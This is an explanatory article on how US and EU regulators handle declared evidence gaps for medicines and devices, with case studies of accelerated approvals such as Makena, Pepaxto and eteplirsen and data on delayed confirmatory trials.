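# How regulators treat openly declared evidence gaps, and how AI deployers should declare theirs

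## What a declared evidence gap is and how a regulator can respond

Regulators often let people use a product while stating in writing that something important about it is unknown. The United States does this through the humanitarian device exemption, which covers medical devices that treat or diagnose rare diseases. eCFR's *Original applications*, the section of the federal regulations on what a company must submit, requires the label of every such device to carry the sentence "The effectiveness of this device for this use has not been demonstrated."

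A regulator might allow that when very few people have a disease. A company may struggle to gather enough evidence that a device for the disease works, and insisting on the usual proof could leave those patients without a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, gives this reason in *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019). The FDA must still find that the device poses no unreasonable risk and that its probable benefit outweighs its risks.

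Other regulators make similar bargains. Drug agencies approve some cancer medicines before anyone knows whether they lengthen life, and bank supervisors let banks use risk models with known flaws. Developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) face a version of this problem because they deploy models with properties that nobody has tested, or that no existing test could establish.

An evidence gap is a question about a product's safety or benefit that the available evidence does not settle. Every product has some. In *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the FDA accepts that some uncertainty is inevitable when it decides on a drug, such as how often rare serious side effects occur and whether the drug keeps working over long-term use. Rare side effects are hard to measure because trials can easily miss them. If a side effect occurs in one person in 10,000,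 a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has only about a one-in-ten chance of including a single case.

A declared gap is an evidence gap that the applicant or the regulator states in writing when the regulator allows the product's use. If doctors discover after five years that a drug damages the heart, and nobody had recorded heart safety as an open question, the gap was undeclared. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) officially calls one sort of declared gap "missing information", which it defines as gaps in knowledge about a medicine's safety, or about its use in particular groups of patients, that could matter clinically. The agency avoids the phrase "important missing information", which international guidelines use, to make clear that a medicine with unacceptable gaps cannot be authorised. Declaring a gap therefore does not excuse it, and a gap that appears in an approved medicine's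 documents in the EU is one that the regulator has already judged tolerable.

### Untested, unverifiable and withheld

The words "we do not know" can describe quite different situations. Suppose someone is buying a used car and nobody has checked the brakes, although any mechanic could do it in an hour. The condition of the brakes is an untested property, one that people could check with known methods but have not. The buyer would also like to know whether the first owner, who kept no records and has since died, ever let the engine overheat. If any overheating left no trace, this is an unverifiable property, one that no available method can establish. The seller also has a garage report about rust under the floor but has not shown it to the buyer. The report is withheld evidence, which exists but is not seen by the person who needs it.

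All of these gaps occur in medicine. A company may never have tested its drug together with another common medicine, though it could. A disease may have too few patients for any trial to enrol enough. A company may also have results that it has not published. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (2019) covers trials that companies ran after the FDA had approved their products. Of the trials that reported results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US register, more than 85% did so over a year after the main data collection ended, and for much of that time the companies may have had answers that doctors lacked.

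Each situation needs a different remedy. A deadline for a study makes sense when a property is untested. When a property can't be verified, a study won't help, and the regulator has to decide whether to accept the gap indefinitely and on what terms. Withheld evidence needs to be disclosed, which takes no new research. *Using the Constrained Disorder Principle to Navigate Uncertainties in Biology and Medicine* (2024) draws a related distinction for decisions under uncertainty. It separates information that nobody can get from information that the decision-maker lacks but believes someone else may have, and notes that the second possibility affects how attractive a bet looks. For example, a buyer who suspects there is a hidden garage report will reasonably offer less for the car.

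A better instrument can make an unverifiable property testable, and the property then counts as untested until someone tests it. A declaration that a property is unverifiable therefore needs a date.

### Some terms from drug approval

Drug regulators have the longest experience with declared gaps, and a few of their terms recur throughout the subject.

The central judgment in an approval is the benefit-risk balance. The FDA decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks when doctors use it as labelled, taking into account the uncertainties about both and the ways the risks can be managed. It judges this for the intended patients as a group, so it may turn down a drug that some individuals would willingly take. The judgment is qualitative, and reviewers set it out in a table with one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons, so evidence gaps are routinely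 recorded.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the new treatment and which receive a comparison, such as an existing drug or a placebo. This makes the two groups similar on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. In a single-arm trial, every patient receives the new treatment, so researchers have no such comparison group.

A trial's endpoint is what it measures. Patients with cancer mostly want to live longer or feel better, but survival can take years to measure. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, stands in for the outcome patients care about. It saves time but creates an evidence gap, because a drug can shrink tumours without lengthening anyone's life. A confirmatory trial, which companies usually finish after approval, tests whether the predicted benefit is real. *Considerations for Single-Arm Trials to Support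 Accelerated Approval of Oncology Drugs* (2024) describes confirmatory trials as often randomised, usually with survival as the measure of benefit.

In American usage, a drug's label is the approved text for doctors on what the drug is for, who should not take it and what can go wrong. Its most prominent warning is in a box. In the EU, this material appears in a summary of product characteristics for health professionals and a leaflet for patients. The EMA uses "labelling" to mean only the words on the packaging.

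### What a regulator can do about a gap

A regulator who knows that the evidence is incomplete has more choices than yes and no:

- Refuse the product.
- Wait. Patients can receive the product only inside studies until the evidence improves.
- Approve it, with a duty on the company to do further studies.
- Restrict who may use it, for instance to patients who have no alternative, or to hospitals that meet certain conditions.
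- Warn users, usually on the label.
- Charge for the uncertainty, as bank supervisors do when they make a bank add a margin to its risk estimates.
- Exempt the product from the usual test. The law on humanitarian devices does this for effectiveness, and the FDA points out that it does not demand effectiveness data after approval either.

Regulators combine these responses freely, but only waiting and requiring further studies are designed to produce the missing evidence. A warning or a restriction limits the harm if the product turns out badly, and a charge builds a reserve against that harm.

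Dijk, Krijkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*, reduce the choice to whether patients may have the treatment now and whether research should continue. The answers give four options: reject, approve, approve with research, or allow use only in research. Approving with research often provides the benefits of both access and further evidence. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (2024) explains that use only in research may be better when the treatment has high upfront costs that nobody can recover, when the decision is hard to reverse because doctors would have to change their practice and move patients to another treatment, or when approval would itself make it harder to collect more data.

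### The trade-off between access and evidence

*The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* (2023), drawing on Manski, describes two mistakes a regulator can make when evidence is incomplete: approving a drug that is actually inferior, and holding back a better one because the data are still immature. Avoiding one makes the other more likely.

Suppose 1,000 people develop a serious disease each year, and a new drug has an even chance of working. If it works, it saves 60 of them a year. If it doesn't, its side effects kill 30 a year. A three-year trial would show whether it works. If the regulator waits for the trial and the drug works, 180 people die whom the drug would have saved. If the regulator approves the drug at once and it doesn't work, 90 people die of side effects before the trial ends. The table shows the lives saved over ten years, assuming that the trial result is correct and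 that doctors immediately stop prescribing the drug if it fails.

| Decision | If the drug works | If it does not | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait three years for the trial | 420 | 0 | 210 |
| Approve now, trial ends in year 3 | 600 | −90 | 255 |
| Approve now, trial ends in year 6 | 600 | −180 | 210 |
| Approve now, trial never ends | 600 | −300 | 150 |

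Approving now is the best choice if the trial finishes on time. After that, each year the trial is delayed means 15 more lives lost on average, and by year six approving now is no better than waiting. If the drug has less than a one-in-three chance of working, waiting is better even when the trial finishes on time.

Much therefore depends on whether the trial finishes, and approval weakens the company's reasons to finish it. Before approval, a company has to complete the research to sell its drug. Afterwards it already has the sales, and a bad trial result can end them. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (2020), a comparison of European and American decisions, concludes that companies seem to have "little to lose" after approval. When companies have no duty to do further research, they mostly study other things. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*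 looked at products that the FDA first approved from 2009 to 2012 without asking for new clinical studies, and only 12% of the later company trials dealt exclusively with the originally approved use. Most explored new uses or wider groups of patients, which is where new sales would come from.

Approval may make a trial harder to run, even for a willing company. The FDA has found it hard to enrol patients in studies of devices already on the market, because they can get the device without joining. Regulators at the workshop behind *Towards a coordinated approach for managing accelerated patient access* (2024) made a similar point about drugs, saying that patients may not want to risk being randomised to an inert or inferior treatment.

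A lower standard of evidence also changes which products companies bring forward. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a trial that costs $10 million and that a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval brings in $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million on the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval brings in $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it does. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and an 80% chance that an effective drug passes, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. Cutting a useless drug's chance of passing to 0.5% makes the trial unprofitable again. The model assumes that companies know whether their own drugs work, when often they are guessing too, but the effect runs in the same direction as long as they know more than the regulator does.

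How much uncertainty regulators should accept is still disputed. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026), an advocacy piece, argues for faster approval. It relies on a 1973 analysis by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that the 1962 US law requiring proof of efficacy had slowed new drugs without measurably improving safety. It also cites a calculation that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer drugs would give a useless drug a roughly 24% to 28% chance of passing, instead of the customary 2.5%. That is a reasonable trade for a patient with months to live. But in the example from Bates and colleagues, a useless drug becomes financially worth testing at a 25% threshold if approval would earn more than $40 million, compared with $400 million at a 2.5% threshold.

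Eichler and colleagues argue a more moderate version, summarised in *Technology Assessment vs. Technology Appraisal* (2024), that a regulator's caution can also harm public health and that decisions should reflect how much risk patients accept. Against this, *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (2025) cites research on medicines approved through conditional and accelerated routes in Canada and the United States. Most of them later received low ratings for therapeutic value, and they were more likely to have serious safety problems once on the market. Both sides can be right about their own cases, because how much caution is justified depends on how severe the disease is and what other treatments patients have.

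A regulator could try to calculate the best response to each evidence gap. Dijk and colleagues did this for antibody treatments in people hospitalised with COVID-19, using value-of-information analysis, which weighs what could be learned from a further trial against its cost and the harm of delay. They estimated that the FDA's actual decisions fell short of the ideal by up to $16 billion in expected value, and that their method, using only what was known at the time, would have fallen short by up to $2 billion. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they used the same kind of analysis, with hindsight, to define the ideal. It also covers only one group of drugs in a pandemic.

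For devices, the factors the FDA considers include the alternatives available, how feasible it is to gather more evidence before approval, what patients think of the uncertainty, and how likely the company is to complete the necessary studies within a reasonable time after approval. The agency warns that if the company is unlikely to do so, leaving a large part of the evidence until after approval may not be appropriate.

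## Accelerated approval in the United States

Accelerated approval is the FDA's main way of letting patients have a drug now while requiring the company to finish the research later. The agency created it in 1992, during the HIV epidemic. People were dying while possible treatments were still in trials, and patient groups pressed for earlier access. Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, explains in Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval* that the solution was to let the FDA approve drugs based on surrogate endpoints. For HIV, one such endpoint was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A trial could show within months whether a drug raised it.

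Makers of cancer drugs have since become the main users of accelerated approval. From 2012 to 2021, 83% of the drugs that the FDA approved this way were for cancers, including blood cancers. Many cancer patients have no good treatment, and a shrinking tumour is an early sign that a drug is having an effect.

### From surrogate to verdict

To qualify for the pathway, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must also show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The evidence for this effect must be as solid as for any other approval, and the declared gap is whether the effect will benefit patients.

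Decades of trials have linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes, so a drug that lowers blood pressure can get regular approval without a trial that counts strokes. Researchers know less about what tumour shrinkage predicts, because a tumour can become resistant to the drug after a few months.

Nobody has quantified "reasonably likely", so the gap is wider for some drugs than for others. Ross and colleagues examined 37 surrogate markers that the FDA accepts for diseases other than cancer, and found that most lacked strong support in published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. FDA officials replied that they also rely on other data, including internal analyses. Ross answered that the agency should then publish that data. If he is right, some of the evidence that seems to doctors to be missing exists, but the FDA has withheld it.

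After approval, the company runs a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't carry it out diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Each decision applies to one indication, or approved use, of the drug. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda lost its approval for certain stomach cancers this way but stayed on sale for many other uses.

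The pathway is meant for properties that are untested but can be verified. *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the FDA would not consider the pathway for a drug if an adequate trial of its benefits isn't feasible. Companies sometimes discover only after approval that the trial isn't feasible. In 2023, Roche stopped selling Gavreto for a type of thyroid cancer because, it said, the confirmatory trial could not be done.

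### The wording on the label

The label of eteplirsen (Exondys 51), a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how the FDA discloses the gap. It states that the drug was approved based on an increase in dystrophin, a muscle protein, "observed in some patients", and that continued approval "may be contingent upon verification of a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials". Sarepta (2026), which sells the drug, reproduced this wording in a June statement.

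A careful reader can learn from the passage which surrogate the FDA relied on and that nobody has verified a benefit. The passage omits when the trial is due and whether it has begun. The word "may" leaves the FDA free to keep a drug on the market after its trial fails, which the agency sometimes does.

Under the FDA's December 2024 draft guidance, the label's section on approved uses must briefly describe the limits of the drug's usefulness and any uncertainty about its expected benefits. It must also direct readers to the section on clinical studies.

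Companies can accompany the disclosure with more confident language. In the same June 2026 statement, Sarepta wrote that eteplirsen "has met the full statutory standards for safety and effectiveness". This is legally correct, because accelerated approval is a full approval, not a permit for experimental use. But a parent who read only that sentence would not guess that the drug's benefit was still unverified ten years after it reached the market.

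### What the law of December 2022 changed

For its first thirty years, the pathway depended heavily on companies' willingness to finish their trials. The FDA could withdraw an approval, but a company that objected was entitled to a formal hearing, and withdrawal could take years. In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) as part of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023.

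The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, or to start within a set time afterwards. It must set the trial's conditions by the day of approval, and these can include the study protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the reports. A company that fails to pursue its trial diligently breaks the law and gives the FDA grounds to withdraw the approval.

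Congress also replaced the old hearing with a faster procedure. The FDA notifies the company and explains its reasons, and the company can meet the commissioner or a deputy and appeal in writing. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the issue. The FDA can use this procedure when a trial fails, when a company neglects its trial, when other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or when the company promotes the drug with false or misleading claims.

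In January 2025, the FDA issued a second draft guidance that addressed when a trial counts as "under way." The term could mean very little if a company only had to register a trial and open it at one hospital. According to *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the agency generally intends to look for a completion date that fits a diligently run trial, progress and plans that make timely completion credible, and at least some enrolled patients. It also wants to discuss the expected completion date before the company applies.

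A company can also use one trial for both purposes, an approach the FDA described in its 2023 draft guidance on cancer drugs. The company randomises patients from the start, applies for accelerated approval when it has results on tumour response, and follows the same patients until it can measure survival. By the time the drug is on sale, many or all of the patients have already joined the trial. In a 2025 cohort study, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require companies to finish recruiting before approval.

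If a company has to delay its application while it sets up the trial, patients wait longer for the drug. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much sooner the trial's results arrive, which several studies have tried to measure.

### How often the evidence arrives, and when

The best-known count of late trials comes from the Inspector General of the US health department, whose office examined the pathway after the FDA's disputed approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021. Of 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of that year, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Thirty-five of these, about a third, were past their original completion dates, by more than a year and a half on average. The Inspector General calculated that from 2018 to 2021 the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue.

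That count describes the pathway before FDORA and is little guide to whether the drugs worked. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff identified 129 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2013 to 2023 and concentrated on the 46 with at least five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 of them (63%) to regular approval, and 10 (22%) had been withdrawn. The other seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%).

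The FDA often accepts a second surrogate, so more drugs converted to regular approval than showed such a benefit. Of the 48 conversions in Liu and colleagues' sample, 19 rested on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and 7 on tumour response. One went through despite a negative trial. Progression-free survival is usually more informative to doctors than tumour shrinkage, but it often fails to predict whether patients will live longer. In those cases, conversion removed the warning from the label while part of the original question remained open.

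Tibau and colleagues covered a longer period, tracking all 166 accelerated approvals granted for cancer from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%), companies or the FDA had withdrawn 30 (18%), and 34 (20%) were still open. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. Of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions, 34 showed a significant gain in survival, equal to one in five of the original 166 approvals. The true share of drugs that lengthen life could well be higher, because some trials measure survival too early to detect a difference, and in others patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease worsens.

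These medians probably make the pathway look faster than it is. Tibau and colleagues left out the 34 open approvals when they calculated the times, and including an approval that has been open for eight years would have raised the medians. But some of the 34 had been open for only two years.

Confirmatory trials produced answers much earlier when they were already running at approval. Three analyses give similar figures, including one from Project Confirm, the FDA's programme for tracking accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, and a 2018 analysis of 93 cancer indications in *JAMA Oncology*. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* describes the Project Confirm analysis.

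| Analysis | Trial running at approval | Trial not yet running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project Confirm, average time to conversion | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| *JAMA Oncology* 2018, median time to verified benefit | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |
| Tibau and colleagues, median time to conversion | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |

The analyses cover many of the same drugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Part of the difference arises because a trial that starts after approval still has its whole course to run. Precision Medicine Online cites a 2023 study in which such trials took a median of 18.5 months to begin. Companies with strong drugs and plenty of money may also be more likely to start early, and would have finished sooner anyway. Requiring an early start doesn't improve a company's drug, so it may speed up trials by less than the difference suggests.

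Tibau and colleagues found signs of this. Drugs that later proved to lengthen survival converted in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the others. Drugs with a boxed warning took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for those without one. The slow trials therefore tended to involve the drugs that patients had most reason to worry about. The researchers advise doctors and patients to treat a delayed trial as a warning sign.

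A good trial result adds very little to a company's sales, which helps explain the delays. Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor at Emory University, and colleagues studied prescriptions for 29 cancer indications. Prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by one more point after conversion to regular approval.

A regulator can also get more trials finished on time by lowering its requirements. In another study, Parikh and a colleague compared the wording of the FDA's requirements and found that companies were more likely to submit on time, and to win conversion, when the FDA accepted endpoints other than overall or progression-free survival. The FDA didn't seem to be more lenient when the disease was rarer or recruiting was expected to be harder. Published figures for on-time completion could therefore improve while doctors learn less from each trial.

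It is too early to know how much FDORA has helped. Nearly all the approvals in these studies came before the law took effect. The typical wait is about three years, so results for the first drugs approved under the new rules would only now be coming due. The FDA had already become stricter in 2021, when it pressed companies to give up cancer indications whose trials had failed. Liu and colleagues found that over their study period the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6.

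### Makena and Pepaxto

Makena stayed on the market for twelve years without confirmation of its benefit. Pepaxto was the first drug that the FDA removed using the faster procedure. The benefit of eteplirsen is still unconfirmed.

| | Makena | Pepaxto | Eteplirsen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Preventing premature birth | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | Duchenne muscular dystrophy |
| Accelerated approval | February 2011 | February 2021 | September 2016 |
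| Confirmatory trial began | November 2009 | 2017 | July 2020 |
| Confirmatory trial reported or ended | Reported in 2019 | Reported in 2021 | Ended in September 2026 |
| Outcome | FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020 and ordered it in April 2023 | FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and ordered it in February 2024 | Still under accelerated approval in June 2026 |

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. In the 463-woman trial behind its approval, 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Fewer early births should mean healthier babies, but the trial was too small to show that this happened.

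The confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA approved Makena, so a rule that trials must be under way would not have prevented the delay. Recruitment was slow because doctors in the United States soon prescribed the drug routinely, and few women there would accept the risk of getting a placebo. The company recruited mostly in Russia and Ukraine, and needed nearly nine years to complete a trial of about 1,700 women. The drug made no difference to early births or to the babies' health. Eleven per cent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo.

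Removing the drug then took another three and a half years. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal. The company argued that the women in the new trial had been at lower risk than typical American patients, and it used its right to a hearing, which the FDA did not hold until October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. Enrolment targets might have exposed the first delay earlier, and the faster procedure is meant to shorten the withdrawal process.

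The FDA approved Pepaxto on a surrogate measure, after tumours responded in 24% of 97 patients in a single-arm trial. The company had already finished recruiting 495 patients for the confirmatory trial, which compared Pepaxto with an existing drug, so results came within months of approval. Pepaxto held the cancer back for longer, but patients who took it lived a median of 19.8 months, compared with 25.0 in the other group. The difference in survival could have been due to chance.

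The maker, Oncopeptides, stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in October 2021, but a few months later it decided to fight to keep the approval. Under the new procedure, the FDA took about seven months from proposing withdrawal to a final decision, compared with thirty for Makena. The new procedure explains only part of the difference, because Oncopeptides had no American sales left to protect and the advisory committee had already voted 14 to 2 against the drug in 2022. European regulators reviewed the same trial and in August 2022 authorised the drug for a narrower group of patients, in whom they judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

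### Eteplirsen and its sister drugs

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease, almost always affecting boys, in which muscles waste away because they lack a working form of the protein dystrophin. Eteplirsen, which suits only boys with certain mutations, makes cells skip a section of the dystrophin gene so that they can produce a shortened version of the protein. In the study that supported approval, average dystrophin in 12 boys rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks. FDA reviewers doubted that such a small amount would help, but the head of the agency's drug centre, Janet Woodcock, overruled them.

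The study that the FDA demanded in exchange was not designed to fully settle the question. According to BioPharma Dive, the agency required it to test only whether higher doses work better, not whether the drug slows the disease. DataLookout's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*, which tracks changes to the trial's public registration, describes the design. Boys receive 30 (the approved dose), 100 or 200 mg per kilogram each week for up to 144 weeks, with no placebo group, and researchers score how well they move.

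If boys on the higher doses do better, that will be good evidence that the drug can work, but not that the approved dose does. If all three groups do equally well, it could mean that the drug works fully at the lowest dose or that it doesn't work at all.

The trial was also slow. It started in July 2020, almost four years after the approval. Treatment lasts nearly three years, so the trial could not have ended before the spring of 2023 even if every boy had joined on the first day. Recruiting 160 boys with the right mutations took much of the remaining time. The trial grew to 59 sites in 26 countries, with only three sites in the United States. The expected completion date moved from October 2024 to February 2026, back to November 2024, and then to October 2026. NeurologyLive and others reported that the trial would finish towards the end of 2024. It ended on 7 September 2026, less than two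 weeks before the tenth anniversary of the approval.

Sarepta had less reason to hurry than patients did because it was already selling the drug. It also sells two similar drugs for boys with other mutations, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, which the FDA approved in 2019 and 2021, again based on dystrophin levels. Sarepta earned $965.6 million from the three drugs in 2025, when none had a confirmed benefit.

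The two sister drugs did have a placebo-controlled confirmatory trial, called ESSENCE, with 225 boys by Sarepta's count. It took nine years and failed in November 2025. After 96 weeks, boys on the drugs were not significantly faster at climbing four steps than boys on placebo. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial* notes that the company had changed the main measure less than a year earlier. It had previously been the distance boys could walk in six minutes.

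Sarepta still wants regular approval for both drugs. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, blamed the pandemic, when boys missed doses and were mostly confined to home. The company adds that the trends favoured treatment, and that patients in everyday care needed night-time ventilation 7.5 years later than similar untreated patients. The trends could be due to chance, especially since Sarepta did some of the analyses after seeing the results. The treated and untreated patients in the ventilation comparison may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their doctors.

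According to Ingram, the FDA had earlier told Sarepta that it would seek withdrawal only "in a scenario where no relevant analysis would confirm a clinical benefit". A company that can run enough analyses will usually find a favourable one. Sarepta also expects that merely completing ESSENCE will satisfy its main post-marketing requirement, but a company can complete a trial without confirming a benefit.

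BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure* reports that the drugs could be withdrawn if the FDA refuses to convert their accelerated approvals to full approval. The agency must decide by 28 February 2027. It converted Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, within a year of its 2023 accelerated approval, although Elevidys had also missed its main goal in a late-stage trial. The FDA is also becoming more lenient towards rare disease treatments in general. *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the agency announced a plan to "reimagine" how it regulates them, with more flexible reviews.

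### The case for early access

The delays and failures have to be weighed against the benefit to patients of getting drugs earlier. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that the pathway has brought important cancer drugs to market about three years earlier than the traditional route. Someone with advanced cancer may not live three years. Keytruda received accelerated approval for a form of lung cancer in 2015 and regular approval the following year. Retevmo, another cancer drug, took four years to convert to regular approval for one type of thyroid cancer, and patients could use it throughout that time.

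Patients may also reasonably accept worse odds than a regulator would choose for them. Gregory Meyer, a regulatory consultant, told Precision Medicine Online that parents who know their child will die by their late twenties "want anything that they can get right now". This is a strong reason to let them have an unproven drug, but a much weaker reason to let the trial finish late, since the same parents would want to know whether the drug works and whether their child should try something else.

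Defenders of the pathway also argue that a failed trial doesn't always mean a useless drug. A drug can fail in newly diagnosed patients and still help people who have run out of other treatments. Companies often run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, partly because those patients are easier to recruit. In the sample that Liu and colleagues studied, 30 of the 48 conversions were for a different indication from the original. In Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval*, Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's cancer chief, warned against a knee-jerk reaction to failed trials, though he conceded that the agency should explain its decisions better to the public.

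Sometimes a trial fails because researchers haven't yet worked out whom to treat, or how. The FDA approved the lung cancer drug Iressa in 2003. A large trial later found no significant survival benefit, and in 2005 the agency restricted the drug to patients already taking it. Meanwhile, researchers discovered that Iressa works mainly in tumours with a particular mutation, and in 2015 the FDA approved it for those patients. The leukaemia drug Mylotarg left the American market in 2010 after its confirmatory trial found no benefit and more early deaths. It returned in 2017 at a lower dose.

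Neither history shows that the FDA should have left the drug on general sale after the failed trial. Iressa's restriction spared many patients a treatment that would not have helped them, and both drugs came back because researchers produced new evidence. Keeping an approval after a failed trial is reasonable when there is a specific explanation for the failure and a further trial, with a deadline, to test that explanation; otherwise the declared evidence gap stays open.

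Tightening accelerated approval could also push companies towards routes where no one declares the gap. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a 2026 study in *JAMA* that examined two decades of FDA approvals for adult cancers. Most were regular approvals that expanded the use of a drug based on surrogate endpoints. Under regular approval, the label does not warn that the benefit awaits confirmation, and the company does not have to run a confirmatory trial to keep the approval.

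## Conditional marketing authorisation in the European Union

An accelerated approval in the United States stands until the FDA withdraws it. The European Union's closest equivalent, the conditional marketing authorisation, lasts for one year and must be renewed until the company has supplied the missing evidence. The EMA's committee for human medicines (CHMP) assesses the medicine, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision. The first medicine authorised this way was the cancer drug Sutent, in July 2006.

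### Conditions and obligations

The route is open to medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, for rare diseases and for public health emergencies. A medicine must also meet four requirements, which the EMA official Marcal (2023) listed in *Conditional Marketing Authorisation*, a presentation to an American workshop:

- Its benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far.
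- The company will probably be able to provide comprehensive clinical data later.
- It meets an unmet medical need, because there is no satisfactory treatment or because it is a major improvement on the existing ones.
- The benefit to public health of having it now outweighs the risk from the missing data.

If nobody could ever gather comprehensive data, the company has to apply instead for authorisation under exceptional circumstances.

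The EMA's *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements* (2016) describes which data can be missing. Except in emergencies, laboratory and manufacturing data must be complete, so any gap must be in the clinical evidence. The trials may have used a surrogate endpoint, as in an American accelerated approval. They may also have measured the right outcome in too few patients or for too short a time.

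In exchange, the company accepts specific obligations to finish studies already under way or to start new ones. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) requires the authorisation to state each obligation and its deadline, and the EMA to publish both. The guideline also calls for an explanation of which questions remain and how each study will answer them. This declaration is fuller than the American label for eteplirsen, which gives no date for the confirmatory trial. The information for doctors and patients must mention that the authorisation is conditional.

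Each year the company reports its progress, and the EMA reconsiders whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Once the company has met all its obligations, it can receive a standard authorisation. If it fails to comply, the Commission must vary, suspend or revoke the authorisation. Under Regulation 658/2007, the Commission can also fine the company up to 5% of its EU turnover in the previous year.

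The EMA can also turn a medicine down at the start if it doubts that the studies will be finished, but such doubts have seldom affected the outcome. The EMA's report on the first ten years, *Conditional marketing authorisation*, records 22 unsuccessful applications. The CHMP doubted the company's ability to provide the data in only one of them, and in that case it had also concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. Companies without a feasible trial may have chosen not to apply.

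### Why the counts of late studies differ

By June 2016, the Commission had granted 30 conditional authorisations, 17 of them for cancer drugs. Eleven had become standard authorisations, and companies had withdrawn two influenza vaccines for commercial reasons. The remaining 17 were still conditional, and the Commission had not revoked or suspended any. Conversion took four years on average and ranged from six months for Sutent to just over seven years for Vectibix, a bowel cancer drug.

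The EMA also reported that companies mostly kept to their deadlines. Of 83 obligations, 59 (71%) had no extension, and 11 had an extension of more than a year. One likely reason is that 48 of the 77 clinical studies the agency required were already running when it recommended authorisation. American confirmatory trials also produce results sooner when they start before approval.

Independent researchers have been more critical. In *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines*, Bloem, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2019) followed 69 obligations for 26 medicines and found that companies submitted data late for 55% of them. In *Post-Marketing Requirements for Cancer Drugs Approved by the European Medicines Agency, 2004–2014*, Cherla, Mossialos and colleagues (2022) examined 200 requirements for 45 cancer drugs at least five years after approval.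 Companies had completed 60%, 10% were still within their deadlines, and 30% were delayed. They cite an earlier study by Hoekman and colleagues of conditionally authorised medicines as further evidence of delays.

| Analysis | What it covered | What counted as late | Share late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMA | 57 completed obligations | Data more than a month after the current deadline, including any extension | 7% |
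| Bloem and colleagues | 69 obligations | Data after the due date | 55% |
| Cherla and colleagues | 200 requirements, most of them for drugs with other types of authorisation | Unfinished after the deadline, or deadline extended | 30% |

The treatment of extensions explains much of the difference. Suppose a company owes results in January 2012, obtains a three-year extension and delivers in October 2014. In its count of submissions, the EMA would treat that company as three months early, whereas Cherla and colleagues treated an extended deadline as a delay.

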